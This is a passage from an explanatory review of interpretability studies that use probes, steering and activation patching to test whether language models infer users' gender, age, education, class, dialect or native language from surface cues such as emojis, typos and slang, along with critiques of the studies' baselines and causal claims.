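comes out close to 1 for texts by women and close to 0 for texts by men. The language model itself doesn't change. If w · x + b is 2 for a new text, the probe gives a probability of 0.88 that a woman wrote it, and if it is −2, the probability is 0.12. For an attribute with several groups, the researcher trains one probe per group against all the others and picks the group with the highest score. The weights also define a direction in activation space, which is why researchers often reuse them for steering.

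Each vector has thousands of entries, so a probe can memorise its training examples. Researchers therefore penalise large weights and report accuracy on texts left out of training. This guards against memorising, but not against cues that appear throughout the collection. If every text labelled "child" mentions homework, a probe could score well on the held-out texts by detecting homework rather than the model's estimate of the writer's age.

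The vector's contents also depend on the token position it is taken from. At the end of the user's message, the vector holds information the model has computed before it starts to answer. Some researchers first append a sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is" and take the vector at its last word. This sentence prompts the model to infer the user's gender, so the vector may contain an estimate that the model would not have made while explaining compound interest.

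### Probes trained on role-played users

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from 2023. They trained reading probes at the appended sentence and control probes at the end of the user's last message. They also used the control probes to steer the model's answers.

The researchers found no suitable collection of real conversations with labelled users, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write both sides of 13,900 conversations. A typical instruction specified a male user and added, "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender." The attribute named in the instruction served as the conversation's label. To check the labels, the researchers had GPT-4 infer the attributes from the finished conversations, and its answers matched the labels in 93% of cases for gender, 95% for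 socioeconomic status and 88% for age. For education, GPT-4 couldn't reach a firm conclusion unless the conversation stated the answer.

Chen and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer on 80% of the conversations and tested it on the other 20%. At the best layers, the reading probes were right 94% to 98% of the time and the control probes 91% to 96%. Accuracy generally rose with depth. The researchers took this as a sign that the probes were not simply picking up the raw text, but accuracy would rise even if they were, because attention first has to bring information about the earlier wording to the last position.

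The reading probe for age matched the labels 98% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-4. Llama-2-Chat-13B is unlikely to infer age better than GPT-4, but the probe was trained on thousands of labelled examples, so it could learn how these two generators portray a child or a pensioner.

Two tests used text by real people. Without further training, the reading probe for gender reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for men and women) of 85% on five comments from each of 3,044 Reddit users, and the control probe reached 70%. This is the paper's best evidence that the probes detect more than the generators' habits, though it covers only gender, and some comments may have contained obvious clues such as "my wife".

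In the other test, 19 people chatted with the model. After six turns, the probes' average accuracy on age, gender and education was 78%. Guessing "adult woman with a college education" every time would have scored higher, at least 82%, because all 19 participants had a college degree or higher, at least 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women.

### A classifier that only counts words

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much of the probes' accuracy the wording alone could explain. Garg trained a classifier on the same role-played conversations, using only the frequencies of single words, pairs of words and sequences of two to four characters, with less weight on those that appear in most conversations. No language model was involved. The table compares its accuracy with that of the probes:

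| Attribute | Always guessing the commonest group (%) | Word and character counts (%, with 95% interval) | Reading probe (%) | Control probe (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Age | 25 | 98 (97 to 99) | 98 | 96 |
| Gender | 50 | 92 (89 to 94) | 94 | 91 |
| Education | 33 | 97 (96 to 98) | 96 | 93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 33 | 96 (95 to 98) | 97 | 95 |

Every reading probe's accuracy falls within the interval for the counting classifier, and every control probe is less accurate than the classifier. The users' messages alone were enough for 91% to 98% accuracy, so the clues were in what the role-played users wrote.

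Garg proposes judging any probe score against two reference points. The floor is the best score achievable from a simple description of the input, and the ceiling is the best score achievable from the full input. For a numerical target T and a simple description O, the floor is the share of T's variance that O can explain:

floor = 1 − (average variance of T once O is known) / (variance of T)

The ceiling has the same form, with the full input in place of O. For categories such as gender, Garg uses accuracy instead. The gap between floor and ceiling is the headroom, and a probe's normalised score is the share of the headroom that it recovers:

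share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Nobody knows the true ceiling for the role-played conversations, so Garg sets it to 1. With the rounded figures for gender, the reading probe recovers

(0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.25

of the headroom. The paper gives 0.27, based on unrounded figures. The shares for age and socioeconomic status are 0.11 and 0.14, and the share for education is −0.24, because the probe scored below the floor.

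These shares are very unstable because the headroom is only 0.02 to 0.08. If the floor for gender were at the bottom of its interval, 0.89, the probe would recover 0.45 of the headroom, and if it were at the top, 0.94, the probe would recover none. The share would also double, from 0.25 to 0.50, if some conversations gave no clue to gender and the best possible accuracy were therefore 0.96. Garg therefore relies on the direct comparison of accuracies.

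Some of what the classifier learned may be the generator's style rather than anything about people. When Garg trained it on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, accuracy was 88% for age, 90% for socioeconomic status and 76% for gender, compared with 93%, 97% and 77% for classifiers trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's conversations. The differences for age and socioeconomic status support Garg's interpretation. Accuracy for gender barely differed, so Llama-2-Chat's conversations probably just reveal less about gender.

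### What the objection leaves open

As Garg points out, these results show only that the published accuracies can't establish that the model has a user model. They don't show that it lacks one. Even if Llama-2-Chat estimated every user's age perfectly, a word counter would match it if the older users mentioned grandchildren and the younger ones homework. A probe has almost no room to improve on a 98% baseline, whatever the model represents.

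The control probes' lower scores also don't show that an estimate is missing. The counting classifier takes the whole conversation as input, while a control probe gets only 5,120 numbers from one position, where the model also needs to represent the request. A model could keep a compact estimate of the user's age there and discard most of the wording that led to it.

Chen and colleagues also have one piece of evidence that doesn't rely on a classifier trained on labelled data, which could have learned the generators' habits. They applied the logit lens to a conversation in which the model declined to state the user's gender. The correct gender appeared as the predicted word in intermediate layers before the last two layers replaced it with the beginning of a refusal. But this is a single example, and the user had asked the model about gender.

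To settle the question, Garg suggests using data in which the wording doesn't give the attribute away. Useful data would still reveal the attribute to a reader with enough knowledge of the world, but not to a classifier that knows only the probe's training examples. If the text revealed nothing, the model would have no basis for inferring the attribute, and the probe again couldn't outperform the classifier.

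One way to do this is to train a probe on one kind of wording and test it on another. Garg found that this works well for probes that detect whether a statement is true. In an earlier study, researchers had trained such probes on comparisons of numbers and tested them on statements about Spanish translations. A word-count classifier trained on the number statements scored 49% on the translations, no better than guessing, while the probes scored 97%. The probes therefore achieved (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94 of the possible improvement over word counts.

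Texts that contradict a stereotype would also help, such as formal writing by teenagers whose ages are recorded. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* points out that formal style and older authorship tend to go together in ordinary data, so a probe that detects only formality can look like a probe for age. The teenagers' texts would separate the two, but they wouldn't show whether the model merely registers the formality or wrongly concludes that the writer is older, since a probe might give the same reading in both cases. An incorrect estimate can still influence an answer. In Chen and colleagues' study, one man received suggestions for dresses while the probe classified him as female. A probe used to explain a model's behaviour should therefore track what the model assumes, even when the assumption is false.

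### From "I'm a woman" to "I'm a nurse"

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, trained probes on one kind of cue and tested them on others. They used four open models with 1 to 24 billion parameters: OLMo 2, Qwen3, GPT-OSS and Magistral. In 2,500 training messages, users stated their gender, race and class, and also mentioned somebody with different attributes, as in "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich". These mentions were meant to stop the probes from responding to a word such as "rich" wherever it appeared. Another 500 messages contained no information about the user. They translated a quarter of all the messages into ten other languages so that the probes wouldn't depend on English phrases.

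At the best layer, the probes' AUROC (where 0.5 is chance) was 0.92 for OLMo 2 and at least 0.99 for the other three models. These scores are weak evidence on their own, because the messages stated the answers. A more informative test applied the same probes, without retraining, to messages that gave only a name, a job or a preference.

In Magistral, the gender probe separated common men's and women's first names with an AUROC of 0.989. The race probe separated surnames that are most common among Black and White Americans with an AUROC of 0.984. For 50 occupations, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the probes' readings with US employment statistics. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 if two lists are in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated:

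| Model | Gender reading and share of women in the job | Class reading and hourly wage |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Magistral 24B | 0.79 | 0.43 |

The readings also resembled human stereotypes about food, clothes, music and sport. The researchers compared them with a survey in which 398 Americans had rated 59 items on scales such as masculine to feminine. For GPT-OSS, the gender readings put 92% of pairs of foods in the same order as the survey, with beer at the male end and salad at the female end. The class readings for clothes agreed with the survey on only 51% of pairs, which is about chance.

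OLMo 2's training text is public, so researchers can compare the model's associations with it. In a sample of that text, the share of women among the people described in each occupation correlated with the model's gender readings at 0.80. The correlation for sports was 0.78. These results fit the idea that the model learned the associations from its training text, but correlations can't prove it.

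These results largely answer Garg's objection. Garg didn't analyse this experiment, but a word counter trained on sentences such as "I'm a woman" would have learned almost nothing about "nurse" or "plumber", so it should score close to chance on the occupations. The link between nursing and women must come from the language model, which represents it along the same direction as an explicit statement of gender.

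It is less clear from the experiment whether this direction represents the user. Older word vectors, which were the same for a word in every sentence, already captured associations between jobs and gender, so the probe may respond to the feminine associations of "nurse" regardless of who the nurse is. The sentences about neighbours trained the probe to ignore explicit statements about other people, but users in the occupation test always mentioned their own jobs. Comparing "I'm a nurse" with "My neighbour is a nurse" would show whether the probe's reading depends on whose job it is.

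Steering provides some evidence that the models use these directions to infer traits of the user. Adding the gender direction changed whether a model gave Luna or Max as the user's name, and adding the race direction changed whether it gave France or Nigeria as the origin of the user's parents. These questions were explicitly about the user, so the results don't show that the same directions affect an answer about savings accounts.

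Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, had already tested a similar kind of transfer, partly because they considered Chen and colleagues' data unsuitable. The role-playing models had expressed the users' attributes mostly through stereotypes, which made it impossible to isolate the effect of a stereotype. Neplenbroek and colleagues instead built 14,000 conversations from templates. The user stated an age, gender, race or social class at the start of some conversations but not others. The user then asked about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that were either neutral or stereotypically associated with a group.

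They trained their probes only on the opening messages and included "no information" as a possible answer. Without this option, a probe has to assign every user to a group even if the model has no estimate. All three models they tested, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, inferred users' identities from the stereotyped items, especially their gender and race. For some groups, this happened even after the user had stated a different identity. In one example, a user introduced himself as a man and then talked about clothing design, and Gemma 2 9B treated him as a woman.

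Their probes used the appended sentence "I think the gender of this user is", so the estimates may partly be a response to it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used the last token of each message without adding a sentence, so their experiment is closer to ordinary use. In both studies, however, the cues were things users said about themselves, such as a name, job or hobby. These are content, and a model that uses content to estimate who is writing may not use surface features such as a missing capital letter.

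### Probes on real conversations

Synthetic messages tend to contain clearer cues than real ones. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used about 34,500 real English conversations with chatbots, along with attributes the users reported about themselves. The researchers trained probes on the last token in Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. They never used the same person for both training and testing, so recognising individuals couldn't improve the probes' results.

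The probes' scores are macro F1, which measures how well a probe finds the members of each group without including too many others, and gives every group equal weight. The probes usually beat simple baselines in some of the later layers. Their highest scores were only around 40 out of 100 with all groups, and around 70 with two groups of equal size, where guessing would score about 50. The probes did best on English proficiency, perhaps because spelling and grammar are direct evidence of it.

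The researchers also asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger open model, to state the attributes of the users in one of the two collections. It beat always guessing the most common group on only two of seven attributes, scoring 58.6 against 49.8 on gender and 70.4 against 58.9 on English proficiency. On education, it scored 33.0 against 59.7.

GPT-3.5 did much better on dating profiles, but people write those to describe themselves. A request for haircut advice or directions to a museum reveals less. The kind of text also mattered in older probing research. *SocioProbe* (Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) trained probes on RoBERTa, a model from 2019, to identify the gender of people who wrote Facebook posts. The F1 score was 81 for posts by public figures but only 57 for posts by members of Congress. A single question about compound interest may reveal even less than a politician's post.

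A low score can therefore mean that the text contains little information, not that the model fails to represent it. Garg showed this with small models trained on a statistical task for which the floor and ceiling are known exactly. When the data became noisier, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe recovered about the same share of the headroom between floor and ceiling, 0.78 before the change and 0.82 after. Nobody knows the ceiling for the real conversations, so the low scores don't show that the models failed to represent clues to the user's identity.

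Even a probe that scores above chance may be detecting topics rather than an estimate of the user. In one of the two collections, younger people talked more about looking for jobs and women talked more about recipes, so a probe that detected these topics would predict age and gender better than chance.

Topics also affected the models' advice more than the users' attributes did. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues ended each conversation with a question about what salary to ask for. For two people who had discussed different topics, Gemma's recommendations differed by an average of $1,678 if they belonged to the same demographic group and $1,681 if they didn't. For two people who had discussed the same topic, the figures were $1,494 and $1,508. A different topic added roughly $180 to the difference, while a different group added between $3 and $14.

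This counts against the idea that the models accurately infer users' attributes and adjust their salary advice to match. It is weaker evidence against the models adjusting their advice based on mistaken inferences, because the researchers grouped people by their real attributes. If a model classified every lowercase message as a teenager's, it might give the same simplified answer to adults and teenagers who type that way. The averages for the real age groups could then be almost identical, even though the model's inference about age had changed what many adults were told.

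## Which surface features shift the model's estimate of the user?

Adding an emoji shifts a probe's estimate of the user's gender more than any other small edit tested so far. Among changes of style, more complex grammar shifts the education estimate the most. Lowercase and typos lower that estimate, but seldom enough to change the predicted level. These findings come from the 520 minimal pairs in *What gives you away*. Its probes were trained on role-played users, so the results may partly reflect how language models portray women or people with little schooling. Other researchers have traced dialect and slang inside models without role play, but much of what they found could represent the text itself rather than a guess about the writer.

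### Changing one feature at a time

The author measured how much each edit changed the outputs of five probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. Four probes, for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, follow Chen and colleagues' method, and the fifth is for mood. The ten kinds of edit were emojis, slang, more complex grammar, altered orthography (such as lowercase or missing punctuation), words about price, emotional framing, statements about the user, British spelling, synonyms, and expanded contractions ("I am" for "I'm").

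The movements are measured in logits. A probe's logit is the sum w · x + b, which the probe converts into a probability. An emoji moved the gender logit by 0.62 on average, compared with 0.035 for a random edit. The z-score is this difference divided by the standard deviation expected from chance. It was 23.4 here, so the standard deviation was (0.62 − 0.035) / 23.4 = 0.025 logits. Because the standard deviation can be this small, a very large z-score can accompany a modest change in the probe's output.

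The main results were as follows (a dash means that the post gives no figure):

| Edit | Attribute | z-score | Change in the prediction |
|---|---|---:|---|
| One emoji | Gender | 23.4 | 15% flipped, all from male to female |
| Statement about the user | Gender | 14.2 | – |
| Emotional framing | Gender | 11.8 | – |
| Slang | Gender | 8.9 | – |
| Altered orthography | Gender | 7.0 | – |
| More complex grammar | Education | 7.2 | Estimate rose by about 17% |
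| Statement about the user | Education | 6.8 | – |
| Lowercase or missing punctuation | Education | – | 7% flipped downwards |
| Typos | Education | – | 8% flipped, all but one downwards |
| Words about price | Socioeconomic status | – | 27% flipped |
| British spelling or expanded contractions | All five | – | Almost none |

Some of these edits also change what the user is asking for. A model should answer a request for the "cheapest" hotel differently from one for a "five-star" hotel, whatever it assumes about the user's income.

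An emoji has a higher z-score for gender than a statement about the user because the statements also covered things like years of work experience, which are weak evidence of gender. When a message did state the user's gender, as in "as a mum of three", the reading moved by about 2.75 logits, more than four times the average for an emoji.

The percentages for lowercase and typos are based on few messages. The 520 pairs cover ten kinds of edit, an average of 52 pairs per kind, so 7% or 8% is about four messages. The savings question with "compund intrest" would probably get a lower education reading than the tidy version, but would most likely stay in the same group.

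Emojis also flipped 25% of predictions about socioeconomic status and 50% of those about mood. The mood result is weak evidence about the model's estimate of the user, because the author found separately that the mood probe partly responds to the emotional tone of the whole conversation. The probes read the last token, so placing the emoji at the end of a message might have inflated its effect. But moving it to the middle preserved 89% of the effect on gender and socioeconomic status.

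### Why most predictions don't flip

A neutral message reads as male with a probability of 0.94. In logits, that is

ln(0.94 / 0.06) = 2.75

If an average emoji moves the logit 0.62 towards female, the logit falls from 2.75 to 2.13, a probability of 0.89, and the prediction is still "male". Flipping the prediction for this message would require a shift of more than 2.75.

The 15% of messages that flipped must have started closer to the boundary or moved much further than average. The average shift is enough to flip a message that starts just below 0.65. Some shifts were far larger. In a question about staying calm during turbulence, one emoji moved the reading from 0.88 male to 0.90 female, about 4.2 logits.

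The direction of the flips also depends on the model's initial predictions. If nearly every message starts as male, almost none can flip from female to male, so it is less informative that every flip went towards female. The same problem affects the price words. Luxury words flipped the predicted status in 6 of 10 pairs and budget words in only 1 of 16. The author suggests that the training data may treat the two kinds of language differently, but neutral messages may instead have started closer to the upper boundary. The average movement in each direction would help to distinguish these explanations.

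### Is the male default in the model or the probe?

"As a dad of three" reads as male at 0.996, while "as a mum of three" reads as male at 0.50. One reader found the second figure hard to believe. In logits, the two phrases have equal and opposite effects:

- dad: 2.75 + 2.75 = 5.5, or a probability of 0.996
- mum: 2.75 − 2.75 = 0, or a probability of 0.50

The word "mum" cancelled the model's lean towards male but did not make it lean towards female. Probabilities obscure this symmetry because they have little room to rise above 0.94.

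Another reader objected that the lean might belong to the probe rather than the model. The probe's constant b raises or lowers every reading by the same amount, but it cancels out when comparing two versions of a message:

movement = (w · x edited + b) − (w · x original + b) = w · (x edited − x original)

If the objection is right, the measured movements are still valid, but the absolute readings and the percentages of flips are not.

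The author replied that the probe's training data contained equal numbers of men and women, and that the probe was 94% accurate on gender. A probe can be that accurate on balanced conversations and still classify almost every neutral message as male. Chen and colleagues' conversations averaged 7.5 turns, and the generators had instructions to make the user's gender show. If the role-played women mentioned their gender more conspicuously than the men, the probe could learn to treat a lack of such signs as evidence of a man. The probe also lacks a "no information" option, which Neplenbroek and colleagues added to theirs to address this problem.

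After one neutral message, the author then asked the model directly whether the user was male or female. It answered "male" 78% of the time, and in further tests the probe's figure was 85%. Some of the lean toward "male" therefore seems to come from the model, although the question forced a choice and named "male" first. Reversing the options would show how much the order matters.

Chen and colleagues' study with 19 people is consistent with a similar lean towards male. The probes were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women, averaged over all turns and three attributes. A tendency to guess male would contribute to this gap, but the figures also include age and education, and the sample is small.

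The probe read "My husband and I" as male at 0.97, slightly higher than "My wife and I" at 0.95, but it read "I have a husband" as female. Mentioning a brother, a sister or a gendered name also pulled the reading towards that person's gender. The probe evidently responds partly to gendered words, regardless of whom they describe. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti added their sentences about neighbours to prevent this.

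### Where the effect travels

To see where an edit's effect passes through the model, the author took the ten pairs for each kind of edit in which the probe's reading changed most. The author then used activation patching at the token positions the two messages shared to measure, layer by layer, how much of the difference in the reading remained.

Patching the shared positions in early layers leaves most of the difference, because the information is still at the edited words. By later layers, attention has carried that information to the shared positions, so patching them removes the difference. This shift occurred at a median layer of about 16 for emojis and statements about the user, and about 6 for expanded contractions.

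Emojis and plain statements share no tokens, so the inference explanation would predict roughly that both cues feed into one estimate, which forms about halfway through the network. But two unrelated pieces of information could also reach the last token at similar depths. The patching score for contractions is unreliable because they barely moved the probes.

### The same pattern in four models

The author retrained the probes for Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, and repeated the experiment with all 520 pairs. Ten kinds of edit and five attributes give 50 average effects per model. The rank correlations between these effects and the original model's were 0.91, 0.88 and 0.92. The 31 effects in the main comparison had the same direction in all three models as in the original.

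The sizes of the z-scores varied more between models. The z-score for emojis and gender was 22.4 in Gemma, but 9.9 in the larger Llama and 9.4 in OLMo. A z-score also falls if random edits cause more variation, so emojis did not necessarily have less than half the effect in those two models.

The agreement makes it unlikely that the pattern is a quirk of one small model. But new probes trained on the same role-played conversations would share any bias in them. If the role-played women used more emojis than the men, a probe on any model that represents emojis would learn to associate them with women.

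### What role play can teach a probe

In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) give an example of how surface features might shift a model's estimate of the user. They asked three open models to write messages from users with traits such as "friendly and meticulous", and trained probes to recognise whether the trait was warm or cold, and competent or incompetent. For a "caring, unintelligent" user, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a request that began "hey i dont no alot bout computors". Messages from incompetent users generally contained more informal words and internet slang.

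When a language model is asked to write messages as an unintelligent person, it produces misspellings, so a probe trained on those messages will associate typos with low intelligence. This doesn't show that the model infers low intelligence from misspellings when it answers a real user.

Deas and McKeown's probes did better at most layers than a classifier that counts words. But the probes could still be detecting misspelling itself, which this baseline is too weak to rule out. A word counter treats "computors" and "stuf" as two unrelated words, so it can't learn that misspelling goes with the label. Deas and McKeown acknowledge that it captures style poorly. Garg's classifier also counts short sequences of characters, which should make it better at detecting typos.

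### The control that would help

The obvious control for *What gives you away* is to train a classifier like Garg's on the same role-played conversations and run it on the same 520 pairs and random edits. The classifier also produces a logit for each message, so changes in that logit could go into the same table of edits and attributes.

If its table closely matched the probes', the wording of the role-played conversations would be enough to explain the sensitivities. The experiment would then mainly show how the generating models portray different people. Llama might still infer from emojis that a user is a woman, but these probes couldn't establish that.

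If an emoji shifted the probe's estimate much more than the classifier's, the difference would have to come from the model. For example, suppose men and women used equally many emojis in the role-played conversations, but the women often mentioned their girlfriends. The classifier would give weight to "girlfriends" and none to emojis. But the model might represent the two along a similar direction because they often occur together in its training text, and a probe that learned from "girlfriends" would then also respond to emojis.

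A text-only classifier might reproduce most of the effects of emojis, slang and typos, because these are easy to count. It should do worse with complex grammar, which depends on how words fit together. If so, the link between grammar and the model's estimate of education would be better evidence that the model infers something about the user than the much larger effect of emojis on its estimate of gender.

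*Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) reports such a control, a classifier trained on the surface text, alongside a probe that distinguishes British from Chinese academic personas in Gemma 3 4B. An experimenter could also delete every emoji from the role-played conversations, retrain the probe and repeat the emoji test. Better still, they could train the probe on explicit statements such as "I'm a woman", as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did, and test it on emojis. The probe could not then learn the association from its labels.

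### Dialect leaves a trace that lasts

Researchers can study dialect without role play by writing one text in two dialects and comparing the activations. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave nine open models with up to 12 billion parameters reasoning problems in standard American English and African American English. A probe on the activation at the point of answering identified the dialect at least 99% of the time. When the models received the text one character at a time, the probe's accuracy was still between 86% and 99.6%, so the dialect information in the activations doesn't depend on how the tokenizer splits the words.

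Word counts would also easily distinguish the two dialects, so the more useful finding is that the difference remains when the model answers, as Lee and Lee found for typos.

Yang also measured how similar the activations for the two dialects were at each layer. They differed at first, became much more alike in the middle layers and separated again near the output. At the last layer, the dialect versions were usually closer to the standard text than misspelled, oddly capitalised or translated versions were. Yet dialect lowered accuracy on the reasoning problems by 3.09 points, while the other changes lowered it by only 0.04 to 1.23 points. Overall similarity therefore poorly predicts how much a change affects the answer.

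The models could lose accuracy on reasoning problems with fixed answers without guessing anything about the writer. The African American English text was harder for base versions of the nine models to predict, with the average token about 1.75 times less likely (a difference of about 0.56 on a natural-log scale). Less training on the dialect could explain both this and the lower accuracy.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) went further and changed the dialect representation. The researchers took pairs of tweets in the two dialects and calculated the average difference between their activations at the last token:

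dialect direction = average of (activation for African American English − activation for standard English)

They then used causal tracing, a relative of activation patching, to look for the layers that mattered. This method adds random noise to the words that mark the dialect, restores the original activation at one layer and position, and measures how much the model's preference recovers. They chose four layers in each of six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters and added the dialect direction to those layers.

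Before steering, Phi-4 continued tweets that began in African American English in the same dialect 39.3% of the time. Steering raised this to 58.3%, and the other models gained between 18 and 24 points. When the tweet began in standard English, the models chose a standard continuation about as often as before. In all six models, the preference for standard English was strongest when the tweets contained features such as negative concord, as in "ain't nobody".

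These experiments show that models represent dialect and that this representation affects their output. But a model can continue a text in its own dialect just by recognising the dialect, without representing the writer's race, education or age.

Deas and McKeown come closer to measuring the model's impression of the writer. On matched texts, their probes gave African American English much lower readings for competence than mainstream white English (t = −24.78), and slightly lower readings for warmth (t = −3.89). This resembles a known human prejudice, which the model may well have too. But the role-played incompetent users often wrote words such as "gonna" and "aight", which also occur in African American English, so the probe may be responding to the shared vocabulary. Here too, running a text-only classifier on the same pairs would help distinguish between these explanations.

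### Wording associated with women and men

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, studied wording in the same small Llama model used for the 520 pairs. They had GPT-4 rewrite 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles. One used features that sociolinguists have found more often in women's language, such as hedges, questions like "isn't it?", "we" instead of "I", and adjectives like "lovely". The other was more direct. In separate prompts, they added a man's or woman's name as a sign-off.

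The researchers found information about the style and about the gender of the name in nearly the same parts of the model, in its early layers, and suggest that the model may use style as a proxy for gender. Their other results make this less convincing, because the style changed the documents the models wrote, while the names had no consistent effect. If an estimate of the user's gender caused the change, a woman's name should have produced at least some of it, unless the name influenced that estimate much less than the style did.

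Finding two kinds of information in the same layers also doesn't show that the model represents them in the same way, since an early layer holds information about spelling, topic and grammar too. A stronger test would be to train a probe on the names and apply it to the two styles. If the probe classified the hedged requests as coming from women, the model would be linking the style to gender.

### Signs of a writer's first language

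Learners' English often carries traces of their native language, and models know these traces well. Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities*, gave Llama 3.1 a sentence saying that a learner with a particular first language had written the text that followed. They repeated this for each candidate language and added up the log-probabilities that the model assigned to the essay's tokens:

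score(language) = sum of log P(token | stated language, earlier tokens)

The predicted language was the one with the highest score. If an essay scores −900 with "Turkish" and −903 with "Italian", the model assigns it a probability e³ (about 20) times as high with "Turkish". The researchers masked names, places and nationalities to remove easy clues.

The 70-billion-parameter model correctly identified the writer's native language for 96.0% of essays in one collection with nine languages and 92.0% in another. The first collection may have been in the model's training data, but the second wasn't public when the model came out. With the 8-billion-parameter model, asking for the language directly was only about half as accurate as comparing the scores. So a model can encode how Turkish speakers tend to write English and still fail to name their language when asked.

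This method supplies each hypothesis in the prompt, so it doesn't show that the model would consider the writer's native language without being given the hypothesis. In many of the tests, accuracy also rose steeply as text length increased from 50 to 150 words, and a one-line question about savings offers much less evidence.

Potes Velasco, Pérez Ladino and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Latent Colombian Identity Inferences in Qwen2.5-7B with Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for signs that the model inferred a Colombian identity the prompt hadn't suggested. They used an activation decoder, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, on 30 prompts in Spanish and English. Descriptions of the activations at the end of the prompt mentioned a nationality for 7 of 9 prompts with one subtle Colombian cue, compared with 2 of 10 neutral prompts (p = 0.023). Only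 one of the nine mentioned Colombia, while others named countries such as Spain. The significant result is therefore for nationality in general, and the evidence for a specifically Colombian inference is very thin.

### Slang without a guess about the speaker

Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, studied informal language with sparse features in Gemma-2-9B-IT. To prevent the features from simply detecting slang words, they chose words with both a literal and a slang meaning, as in "a big fire in London" and "that movie was straight fire". They scored each feature by how much more often it was active on the slang uses:

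difference = P(active | slang) − P(active | literal)

In separate rankings for English, Hebrew and Russian, ten features in layer 20 were among the top 100 for all three languages. Across 10,000 random shuffles of the labels, the average overlap was 0.74 features and the highest was 7.

Averaging the directions of these ten features gave a steering vector for informality. Across six other languages, including Japanese and Amharic, moving from the strongest formal setting to the strongest informal one lowered the average formality score from 0.548 to 0.245 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o-mini assigned the scores, which correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.62). Slang and literal uses also differ in meaning and emotion, so the vector probably captures more than register.

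Kialy and colleagues steered the model's own style without changing any estimate of who was asking. Slang in a user's message could similarly activate a representation of casual language, which then makes the answer casual. A probe for gender or socioeconomic status might respond to that representation even if the model forms no separate estimate of the user. Expanding contractions had almost no effect, which is slight evidence against a simple formality detector, but "I'm" is a weak sign of informality.

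Gemma-2-9B-IT is also one of the four models in the 520-pair experiment, so a researcher could test this directly by removing the informality direction from its activations and measuring again how far slang moves the probes. If slang still moved the gender reading as much as before, the probe must be using something else. If the movement disappeared, informality would be a necessary part of the effect. The inference explanation could still hold in that case, because the model might first recognise the language as casual and then use that to guess who is writing.

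## Does the inferred attribute cause the change in the answer?

Changing a model's internal estimate of the user changes its answers. Researchers have shown this in several open models by adding a vector that shifts the estimate while leaving the prompt unchanged. Whether surface features such as typos change answers by shifting this estimate is much less certain. In most of the experiments, researchers impose an estimate they chose rather than the one a typo or an emoji produces. They trace the effect of a surface feature through to the answer in only one example, about a turbulent flight.

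### Splitting an effect into two routes

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. Here the cause is the surface feature, the mediator is the user model and the outcome is the answer. Misspellings in the savings question might lower the model's estimate of the writer's education, which might then lead it to answer with the piggy bank instead of the formula. The inference explanation predicts this indirect effect. The direct effect is everything else that the misspellings do to the answer. It includes the effect of garbled words, but also that of a casual tone that the model copies, so a direct effect alone doesn't confirm the processing explanation. *LLM4Causal* (2023), a system that runs causal analyses on request, reports total, mediated and direct effects.

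Let Y(text, estimate) be the share of answers that contain the formula. The text can be tidy or misspelled, and the estimate can be the one that the model forms from the tidy text or from the misspelled text. Then

total effect = Y(misspelled, misspelled) − Y(tidy, tidy)

indirect effect = Y(tidy, misspelled) − Y(tidy, tidy)

direct effect = Y(misspelled, tidy) − Y(tidy, tidy)

The last two formulas need combinations that never occur on their own, such as a misspelled prompt with the estimate from the tidy one. An experimenter has to create them by changing the activations. Suppose, in an invented example, that the four combinations give these shares of answers with the formula:

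| | Estimate from the tidy text | Estimate from the misspelled text |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tidy text | 80% | 60% |
| Misspelled text | 55% | 30% |

The total effect is 30 − 80 = −50 points, the indirect effect is 60 − 80 = −20, and the direct effect is 55 − 80 = −25. The indirect and direct effects add up to −45, and the remaining −5 appears only when both changes happen together. If an experimenter instead starts from the misspelled prompt and restores only the estimate, the share rises by 25 points, from 30% to 55%. The user model therefore accounts for 40% or 50% of the total effect, depending on the starting prompt. *A Comprehensive Guide to Explainable AI* (2024) lists such non-additive effects among the reasons why mediation analysis is hard to apply to neural networks.

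### Steering with a probe's weights

To change the estimate, researchers usually steer with a probe. The probe's weights w point in the direction in which its reading rises fastest, so adding a multiple of w to the activation h raises the reading:

h′ = h + N w

The probe's logit changes by N times the squared length of w, so it falls when N is negative. If w has length 0.5 and N is 8, the logit rises by 8 × 0.25 = 2.

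The length of the added vector depends on both N and the length of w. Neplenbroek and colleagues set N to 1 for Llama 3.1 8B, 2 for OLMo 2 7B and 200 for Gemma 2 9B. Gemma's probe weights were about 100 times smaller than Llama's, so its added vector was only about twice as long. They added the vector at ten layers in the later part of each network.

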